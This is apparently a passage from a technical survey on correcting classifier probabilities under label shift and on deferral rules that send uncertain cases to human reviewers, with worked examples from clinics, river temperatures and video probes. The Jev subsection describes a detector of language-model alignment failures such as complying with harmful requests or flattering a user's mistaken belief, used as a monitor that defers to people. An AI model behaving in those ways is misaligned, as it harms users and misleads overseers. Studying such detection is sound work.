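LaSCal also has the weakness of any method that adjusts only a temperature. For the cruder classifier in the clinic, the temperature that minimises the squared gaps is exactly 1, so LaSCal would leave a 90% score unchanged even though it correctly estimates that the score means 32%. A clinic would do better to use the estimate as a warning and correct the probabilities with the class weights.

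### Comparisons since 2025

Moreo proves that calibrating a model on unlabelled test data, estimating the class prior and predicting the model's accuracy are equivalent problems for two classes. A perfect method for any one of them solves the other two. The average of the calibrated probabilities is the prior, and the prior among cases with the same score is the calibrated probability for that score. Accuracy can be calculated from the priors among predicted positives and predicted negatives. In the clinic, 45 of the 140 predicted positives are sick and 855 of the 860 predicted negatives are healthy, so accuracy is 90%.

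Moreo then compared 16 calibration methods under label shift, on ten tabular data sets with four kinds of classifier. Every test sample had 250 cases, with a share of positives drawn at random between 0 and 100%. EM with bias-corrected calibration had the best average rank, 5.48, followed by plain EM at 5.71 and a new method, DMCal, at 5.77. DMCal finds the class mix that best reproduces the histogram of test scores, then uses that mix to estimate the share of positives in each bin. LaSCal ranked 7.11, and Platt scaling on the training distribution 9.75. On a data set with 2.1% positives, EM cut the squared calibration error of logistic regression, multiplied by 100, from 14.0 to 1.0.

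Running LaSCal before EM gave worse results than EM alone, and sometimes very bad ones. Moreo suggests this is because EM needs probabilities calibrated to the training distribution, while LaSCal calibrates them to the test distribution. EM also failed badly for some poorly calibrated classifiers. With a naive Bayes classifier on the "yeast" data set, EM's estimate of the prior was off by 51 percentage points on average, with or without bias-corrected calibration, whereas always guessing 50% would have been off by about 25.

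The two approaches performed similarly at estimating the prior itself. A version of the confusion-matrix method that uses probabilities instead of predicted classes had an average rank of 4.50, against 4.59 for EM with bias-corrected calibration. A method that compares smoothed score distributions did best, at 4.09. EM's clear lead in the earlier image experiments therefore doesn't carry over to small tabular samples.

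*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes LEIP, which updates the prior one case at a time. It accepts the model's most confident answers and uses their class mix as a first estimate of the prior. If the model finds 80% of the class it recognises least well, LEIP accepts the most confident 80% of cases. It then takes the rest from most to least confident, corrects each with the current mix, and adds its most likely class to the count. Suppose cats and dogs were equally common in training and the 80 accepted images are 60 cats and 20 dogs. If the next image has a 55% probability of being a dog, the correction makes it 71% likely to be a cat, and the count becomes 61 cats out of 81. At the end, LEIP corrects all the cases with the final mix and counts again.

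LEIP requires only that the most likely class be right after each correction, which is weaker than requiring full calibration. The paper reports that LEIP consistently beat EM on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with several kinds of calibration and sizes of shift. Networks are nearly certain about most images in both datasets, and LEIP assumes such certainty. The cruder classifier breaks that assumption. About 14% of its answers are positive, and a 90% score corrected for a prior of 14% is still 59%. No answer changes, so LEIP estimates a prior of 14% instead of 5%.

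### Does the correction help a system that abstains?

An earlier study of abstention includes a comparison with corrected confidence, which the experiments on learned deferral rules lacked. In *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) trained classifiers for two tasks, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones and telling dogs from cats. The training data had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, while the test data had twice as many negatives as positives. They calibrated every model with Platt scaling and used EM to correct the probabilities.

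The measure was the share of positive cases a model catches when it wrongly flags 1% of the negatives. This figure depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so any gain from the correction comes from abstaining on different cases. The table gives the results when the system abstains on 30% of cases.

| How the system picks the cases | Reviews, uncorrected | Reviews, corrected | Cats and dogs, uncorrected | Cats and dogs, corrected |
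|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 36% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Lowest confidence | 44% | 56% | 41% | 52% |
| Most variation under dropout | 46% | 58% | 37% | 45% |
| Largest estimated gain in the measure | 62% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Fumera's thresholds for each class | 70% | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The dropout rule runs the network 100 times with random parts switched off and abstains on the cases where the answers vary most. Shrikumar and colleagues' own rule, based on the estimated gain, uses the calibrated probabilities in place of the missing labels to calculate how much the measure would improve if the system abstained on a given group of cases.

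The correction more than doubled the gain from abstaining on the least confident cases, although it changed the odds only by a factor of two. It harmed only the rule from Fumera and colleagues, which searches the validation data for the best threshold for each class. Those thresholds are tuned to the validation data's class mix and the model's scores on it, so correcting the scores alone can make the rule perform worse. But at 15% abstention, the correction improved even this rule, from 44% to 49% on the reviews and from 40% to 45% on the animals.

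Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the correction on retinal images with five grades of disease. They measured agreement with the true grades by weighted kappa, which penalises mistakes more the further off they are. The correction raised kappa from 0.73 to 0.78 even without abstention, and from 0.78 to 0.83 when the model abstained on the 30% of cases where it was least confident. A rule that abstains on cases whose probabilities lie closest to the class prior scored slightly lower with the correction (0.840) than without it (0.846).

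These results support correcting the probabilities before choosing which cases to defer, and checking any threshold tuned on uncorrected scores. They don't measure what happens to the deferred cases, because the study dropped them and had no reviewer.

### When label shift does not hold

Every method in this section returns an estimate even if the shift is of another kind. In the A/B example with covariate shift, both the confusion-matrix method and EM would estimate the new prior at 0%, although 18% of cases are positive. The correction would then lower every probability to zero, so a deferral rule would classify every case as negative and never defer to a person. Under the concept shift in that example, both methods would return the old prior of 50% and leave the wrong probabilities unchanged.

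Experiments show the same problem. Moreo simulated covariate shift by training language models to recognise favourable reviews from one website and testing them on a growing share of reviews from another. EM calibrated poorly in these tests. Counting the model's positive answers usually gave a better estimate of the prior than EM, the confusion-matrix method or the comparison of smoothed scores. The ranking of the methods was nearly the reverse of the one under label shift, and Moreo concludes that developers should be fairly sure what kind of shift they face before choosing a method. The correction also did not help on a detector of alignment failures, which the next section discusses.

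LaSCal did better under a mixed shift, where Popordanoska and colleagues changed the class mix and also tested on reviews by new users and photographs from new camera locations. Its calibration error was still much lower than that of temperature scaling fitted on the training distribution. But that baseline ignores the shift, so the comparison doesn't show that LaSCal's estimated weights were right.

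Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal that the label-shift assumption is false. Garg and colleagues note that under label shift at least one set of class weights must reproduce the whole distribution of test outputs. Suppose a model gives low, middle and high scores to 10%, 30% and 60% of sick patients, and to 60%, 30% and 10% of healthy ones. Whatever share of patients is sick, 30% of all patients should get a middle score. If 45% do, no prior can explain the data and the clinic should not apply the correction. A model can also pass this check when the assumption is false. One with only two possible outputs, like the model in the A/B example, passes whenever the share of cases it labels type A is between 10% and 90%, whatever caused the change.

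## Repairing the deferral rule

When correcting the class priors without labels isn't safe, a developer can label some cases from the test distribution, or change the rule so that it depends less on the model's probabilities. Tuning the rule on held-out training data doesn't replace either step, because those data have the class proportions of the training distribution rather than the test distribution.

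### Settings that do not carry over

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, measured how well settings tuned in this way transfer, using a public set of children's chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". They trained nine networks on 4,420 images, then fitted a temperature and a decision threshold for each network on 770 images of other patients from the same pool. They tested both settings on the data set's official test images, of which 618 remained after they removed duplicates.

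Temperature scaling barely helped. The average ECE fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it got worse in 9 of 26 runs. Vangala and colleagues also chose thresholds on the validation images to maximise Youden's index, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of sick and healthy children classified correctly. These thresholds gave a balanced accuracy of 0.787 on the test images, compared with 0.870 for the best possible thresholds.

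A change in the class mix can't explain that gap. Like AUC, Youden's index doesn't depend on the mix, so a change in the mix alone would have left the best threshold the same. The images had also changed, mostly those of healthy children. A classifier trained to tell training images from test images had an AUC of 0.898 on normal X-rays and 0.664 on pneumonia X-rays. One of the best networks, ViT-B/16, caught 99.6% of the pneumonia cases but recognised only 62.6% of the healthy children.

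The researchers recovered most of the loss without test labels, raising balanced accuracy to 0.863. They assumed a prevalence and called that share of the images positive, taking the highest-scoring ones. This works when the model still ranks the images well and someone has a credible estimate of the prevalence. But it fixes only how many cases to call positive, and a deferral rule also requires a measure of how doubtful each case is.

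Pooling the images and splitting them again at random would probably have hidden the problem. A model given only file properties, such as image size and compression, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 within the training pool and 0.496 on the official test images. Validation data from the same pool share such quirks with the training data.

### What ten labels buy

Jev is a commercial model that answers typed questions about a text with probabilities instead of writing a reply. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to detect ten kinds of alignment failure in language models, such as complying with a harmful request or deferring to a user's mistaken belief. On 31 benchmarks, they asked Jev one general yes-or-no question about each response.

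Jev ranked the responses well, with a median AUC of 0.886. Its probabilities looked calibrated when the researchers pooled all the benchmarks (ECE 0.047), but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated model. Its average probability on a benchmark typically differed from the true share of failures by 12.5 percentage points.

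The table shows Jev's *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at different thresholds. For the fitted thresholds, the researchers drew labelled items at random and scored the rest.

| How the threshold is set | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Flag every response | 0.568 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 |
| 0.5 after EM, starting from a prior of 50% | 0.571 |
| 0.5 after EM, starting from Jev's average probability | 0.690 |
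| Fitted on 10 labelled items | 0.793 |
| Fitted on 20 labelled items | 0.797 |
| Fitted on 50 labelled items (26 benchmarks) | 0.803 |
| Best possible threshold | 0.849 |

Ten labels gave most of the available gain, and the next forty added very little. Much of the gain came from four benchmarks with rule-based labels, where Jev ranked the responses well but seldom gave a failure a probability above 50%. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, a threshold fitted on ten items lowered F1 by 0.025.

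A threshold fitted for F1 also shouldn't be used unchanged in a deferral rule. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach, or about 0.42 here. Chow's rule sets its thresholds by the costs of errors and reviews, which don't depend on F1.

EM, the label-free correction, made things worse. Jev has no training data for these tasks, so the researchers had to guess the training prior. The benchmarks differ in what counts as a failure as well as in how common failures are.

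In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) got a better result from EM with the same model because their test was closer to pure label shift. They resampled labelled test sets to change only the class frequencies, and used Jev's average prediction on unlabelled cases from the same task as the training prior. EM lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two data sets where the error was largest. On three others the effect was not significant. Even under these conditions, which suit EM, recalibrating on labelled data lowered the error much further.

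With more labels, a developer could replace the model with a fine-tuned classifier. In the same study, such a classifier needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on a set of assistant requests. On the CLINC requests, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

Jev's confidence was still useful for choosing which cases to defer. Keeping the more confident half of its decisions raised median accuracy from 0.793 to 0.933, so a monitor could pass the rest to a person. The exception was social bias, where the most confident tenth of its decisions were all wrong. The labels there recorded differences between paired texts about two demographic groups, which the general question did not describe. Jev was confidently answering a different question, so deferring its least confident cases could not remove these errors.

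### Eight labelled videos

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) tested a similar repair on a *probe*, a small linear classifier that reads a larger model's internal activations. Their probe uses a video-language model's activations to predict whether the video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. A system could use this prediction to decide whether to answer now or wait for more video.

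A probe trained on one collection of videos, where 69% of the clips were "ready", was applied unchanged to another benchmark, OVO-Bench, where 13% were. It still ranked the clips fairly well, with an AUC of 0.748 against 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But at the old threshold, it classified 99.3% of the clips as ready and was right on 13.8%.

The researchers then kept the probe and refitted only its threshold on eight labelled videos from the new benchmark. On OVO-Bench, eight videos supply hundreds of labels, since each has about 93 scored clips. One version refitted only the intercept of Platt scaling, and the other chose the threshold that maximised Youden's index. The table gives accuracy on four target sets.

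| Target data | Share ready | Old threshold | Youden's index, 8 videos | Intercept, 8 videos | Best possible threshold | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 69.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

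Youden's index did worse because it weights both classes equally, while accuracy counts every clip equally. Across seven target sets with a shifted base rate, the old threshold was on average 23 points less accurate than the best one, and refitting it on the eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. In five balanced sets, the old threshold was already within a point of the best, and refitting it the same way reduced accuracy because it added noise when there was no real error to correct. One safeguard is to move the threshold only if the labelled cases differ from the old probabilities by more than chance would explain.

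Even the best threshold beat always answering "not ready" by at most 2.8 points (last column), so the labels mainly stopped the probe from answering too early on nearly every clip. The probe's useful information is in its ranking, which the repair didn't change. A developer should therefore judge a repaired deferral rule by its total cost, not its accuracy.

### When one constant is enough

Refitting only the intercept is enough if the shift moved the log-odds of every case by about the same amount. Label shift does this exactly, and other changes can come close. On OVO-Bench, the probe's average score was 94%, although 69% of the training clips were ready and the share on OVO-Bench was lower. The lower share alone would have reduced the average, so something else had raised the scores. Refitting the intercept still brought accuracy close to the best any threshold could reach.

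Setting new thresholds requires an even weaker assumption, that higher scores still mean higher probabilities. But a deferral rule has two thresholds, and the developer would have to set each one using the few labelled cases with scores near it, whereas they could estimate a single constant from all the labelled cases. With more than two classes, the developer needs a constant for every class but one, and therefore enough labelled cases from each class.

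Suppose the clinic with 5% prevalence labels a random sample of scans to estimate its prior. With ten scans, there is a 60% chance that none is positive, and taking that result literally would mean setting the prior to zero and calling everyone healthy. With 100 scans, the clinic would typically find about five sick patients, and sampling error would typically put the prior odds off by a factor of about 1.6. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, an error of that size raises the total cost from 249 to about 257, compared with 701 with no correction. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends more on the number of labels from the rarer class than on the total number. This may be why ten items were often enough for Jev, whose benchmarks seldom had such rare failures.

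The clinic can't simply count the sick patients among the scans the radiologist reviewed, because those scans aren't a random sample. It can still fit the constant to the gap between the outcomes and the stated probabilities, because the stated probability alone determined which scans the radiologist saw. Applying that constant to the automatic answers assumes that the shift is the same at every score, which the clinic could test by labelling a few random automatic answers.

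Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show how few labels may be left when several steps each need their own. Their system sorts lung cancer patients by the risk of a later event, clearing some without review, flagging others as urgent and leaving the rest to a doctor. They used one labelled group from the new hospital population to fit a constant so that the average predicted risk matched the observed event rate, a second group to set the thresholds and a third to check the outcome. Using the same labels twice would have made the system look safer than it was.

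After the correction, the system needed fewer reviews, but only because it cleared more patients, some of whom later had the event. The thresholds came from prediction sets whose guarantee applied to all patients together. About 23% of the patients had the event, so the sets could include the true outcome for 90% of all patients and still miss it for up to 44% of those with the event.

Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes that problem but works only with enough events. For a 90% guarantee, the second group must include at least nine patients with the event, which takes about 40 patients at this rate. With fewer than nine events, the method can't clear anyone. In the study, the separate thresholds sent nearly everyone back to review, and Li and colleagues conclude that the labelled sample had too few events to support a system with little review.

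A constant that is good enough for one set of costs may not be for another. The concept shift in the A/B example lowered the true rates to 33% for type A and 3% for type B, and matching the new average with one constant gives estimates of 35% and 0.7%. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the rule still makes the right choice for both types, deferring A and answering "negative" for B. If a missed positive costs 100 times as much as a review, the rule should also defer every type B case, because a 3% risk of a miss has an expected cost of three reviews. It doesn't, because the 0.7% estimate puts that expected cost at only 0.7 reviews.

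### Errors with unequal costs

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) study such costs on the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. An ensemble of decision-tree models uses weather and river flow to predict whether the water is too hot on each day from August to November. In their main scenario, a missed hot day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. They chose these figures for illustration rather than measuring them.

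Their framework, EcoTrust, leaves the classifier unchanged and estimates r, the probability that its answer is wrong. If the answer is "safe", an error would be a miss and costs 100. If it is "hot", an error would be a false alarm and costs 3. The rule defers when

r × cost of that error > 1 + (1 − a) × [100p + 3(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of a hot day and a is the reviewer's accuracy. The right-hand side is the price of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. With a perfect reviewer it is 1, so the system defers a "safe" answer when r is above 1/100, or 0.01, and a "hot" answer when r is above 1/3, or 0.333. In terms of p, it reviews every day with between a 1% and a 67% chance of being hot.

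Such a rule needs accurate probabilities near 1%, where skew can do a lot of harm. Hot days made up 69.8% of the training data (before 2011) and 55.4% of the test data (from 2015). If the class mix were the only thing that changed, the classifier's odds of a hot day would be about 1.9 times too high, and the rule would review some days with only a 0.5% chance of being hot.

To estimate r, Yu and colleagues trained a small model on six kinds of signal, including the classifier's confidence, disagreement within the ensemble and distance of the day's readings from the training data. They compared it with Chow's rule applied to the ensemble's confidence, assuming a perfect reviewer. The first row below is calculated from the saving they report for EcoTrust.

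| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, "hot" above 50% | 0% | about 2.6 |
| No review, answers chosen by cost | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| EcoTrust | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1 |

EcoTrust ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869, but it cost more. It had to identify days with an error risk above 1% after learning from 1,195 days, about 98 of which the classifier got wrong, and it sent too many days to review. Choosing answers by cost, with no reviewer, cost nearly as little.

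The learned estimate did better with some poorly calibrated classifiers. It beat Chow's rule on six of 13 ordinary classifiers, and it cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566 for one that the researchers deliberately made overconfident. But most of this advantage seems to come from recalibration, since a simpler model that used only the confidence and the predicted class had about the same average cost. The predicted class matters under label skew. For example, the clinic's cruder classifier is as confident in its unreliable positive answers as in its reliable negative ones, so no correction based on confidence alone can separate them.

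Reviewers' mistakes can cancel the gain from deferral. On EcoTrust's deferred days, a reviewer had to be right 93% of the time to break even, matching the classifier's own accuracy on those days. With a simulated reviewer who was right 70% of the time, the cost was 1.994 per day, or 1.563 if the rule took the reviewer's accuracy into account. The cost was only 0.596 per day when the answers were chosen by cost without a reviewer.

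EcoTrust also keeps the classifier's answer even when another answer has a lower expected cost. Suppose a day has a 30% chance of being hot and the reviewer is 90% accurate. The classifier answers "safe", which has an expected cost of 30, and a review costs 4.2, so EcoTrust defers. Answering "hot" would cost only 2.1. Developers should therefore choose the answer with the lowest expected cost before deciding whether to defer, as with the clinic's corrected answers.

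### Inputs outside the training data

Changing the confidence score is another way to handle unfamiliar inputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes two scores based on the margin between a network's raw logits, because confidence computed from probabilities is sensitive to the scale of the logits. Liang, Peng and Sun report that these scores were more reliable than existing ones under moderate shifts. They use "label shift" for inputs from classes absent from training, which is a different problem from a changed prior. With two classes, the gap between the logits ranks cases exactly as confidence does, so it would not repair a rule that a changed prior had broken.

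EcoTrust instead has a *support gate*, which checks whether an input resembles the training data. It measures how far a day's readings are from the average training day, allowing for how the readings vary together. If the distance exceeds that of 95% of the training days, the gate raises the estimated error risk to at least 50%. With a perfect reviewer, the rule defers on such days whenever an error costs more than twice as much as a review. The gate needs no labels from the new site.

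The researchers applied the whole system, without retraining, to ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. The gate flagged every day at every station, even when they varied the cutoff to put between 1% and 20% of training days beyond it. EcoTrust therefore reviewed everything, at a cost of 1 per day. That policy had the lowest cost at eight stations, and a learned deferral rule had a lower cost at the other two. Chow's rule deferred only 8.2% to 35.6% of days and never had the lowest cost.

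This result is less impressive than it sounds, because any policy that sends everything to a perfect reviewer costs 1 per day. It is a sensible way to start at a new site, and a season of reviews would produce about 120 labels for fitting a local model. But the fallback fails in several situations:

- If the reviewer makes mistakes, reviewing everything can be expensive. At a station where half the days are hot, a reviewer who is 95% accurate costs about 3.6 per day, while calling every day hot costs 1.5. The rule may also stop deferring. With the risk set at 50%, a "hot" answer has an expected error cost of 1.5, and the expected cost of a review exceeds that unless the reviewer is more than 99% accurate.
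- If reviewers can handle only some of the days, the gate doesn't say which to choose, because it has flagged them all. With a 95% accurate reviewer and half the days reviewed, the average cost was 1.773 for EcoTrust, 1.778 for Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review. With less accurate reviewers or smaller quotas, other methods often did better.
- If the labels change but the inputs don't, the gate has nothing to detect. Suppose officials lowered the limit from 18°C to 16°C. The readings would look the same, so the gate would flag no more days than before, and the classifier would go on calling days of 17°C safe, at a cost of 100 each.

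A changed class mix may not trigger the gate either, because a hot day looks the same however common hot days are. The gate can supplement the repairs for label skew but can't replace them.

### Matching the repair to the skew

The table is for two classes unless otherwise noted. If a repair needs labels, they should come from random cases or from cases the system chose by score alone.

| What differs at test time | Repair | Labels needed from the test distribution |
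|---|---|---|
| Only the class priors, and the new ones are known | Multiply by the class weights, then apply the deferral rule | None |
| Only the class priors, and the new ones are unknown | Estimate them with EM or the confusion matrix, then multiply by the class weights | None, but labelled held-out training data, and calibrated probabilities for EM |
| The developer rebalanced the training set | Shift the log-odds back to the original prior; fit a flexible curve if the model is a forest or is overconfident | None for the shift; many cases with the original class mix for the curve |
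| All log-odds are off by about the same amount, for any reason | Refit the intercept | Enough to include several cases of the rarer class, or about 100 at a prevalence of 5% |
| The probabilities are also too extreme or too close to 0.5 | Refit the slope and the intercept | Dozens of cases of the rarer class, often more |
| New equipment changes the scores but the patients are similar | Match the new scores to the old distribution | None, but some to check the result |
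| The large model in a cascade is unevenly accurate after skewed training | Correct the small model's probabilities, then train a deferral rule on both models' results | Thousands; the CIFAR-100 experiments used 5,000 |
| Inputs lie outside the training data, or belong to new classes | Send them all to review if the reviewers are accurate and have time, then fit a local model | None to begin with; the reviews supply them |
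| The labelling rule has changed | Relabel cases under the new rule, then recalibrate or retrain | New labels for every kind of case that the change affects |
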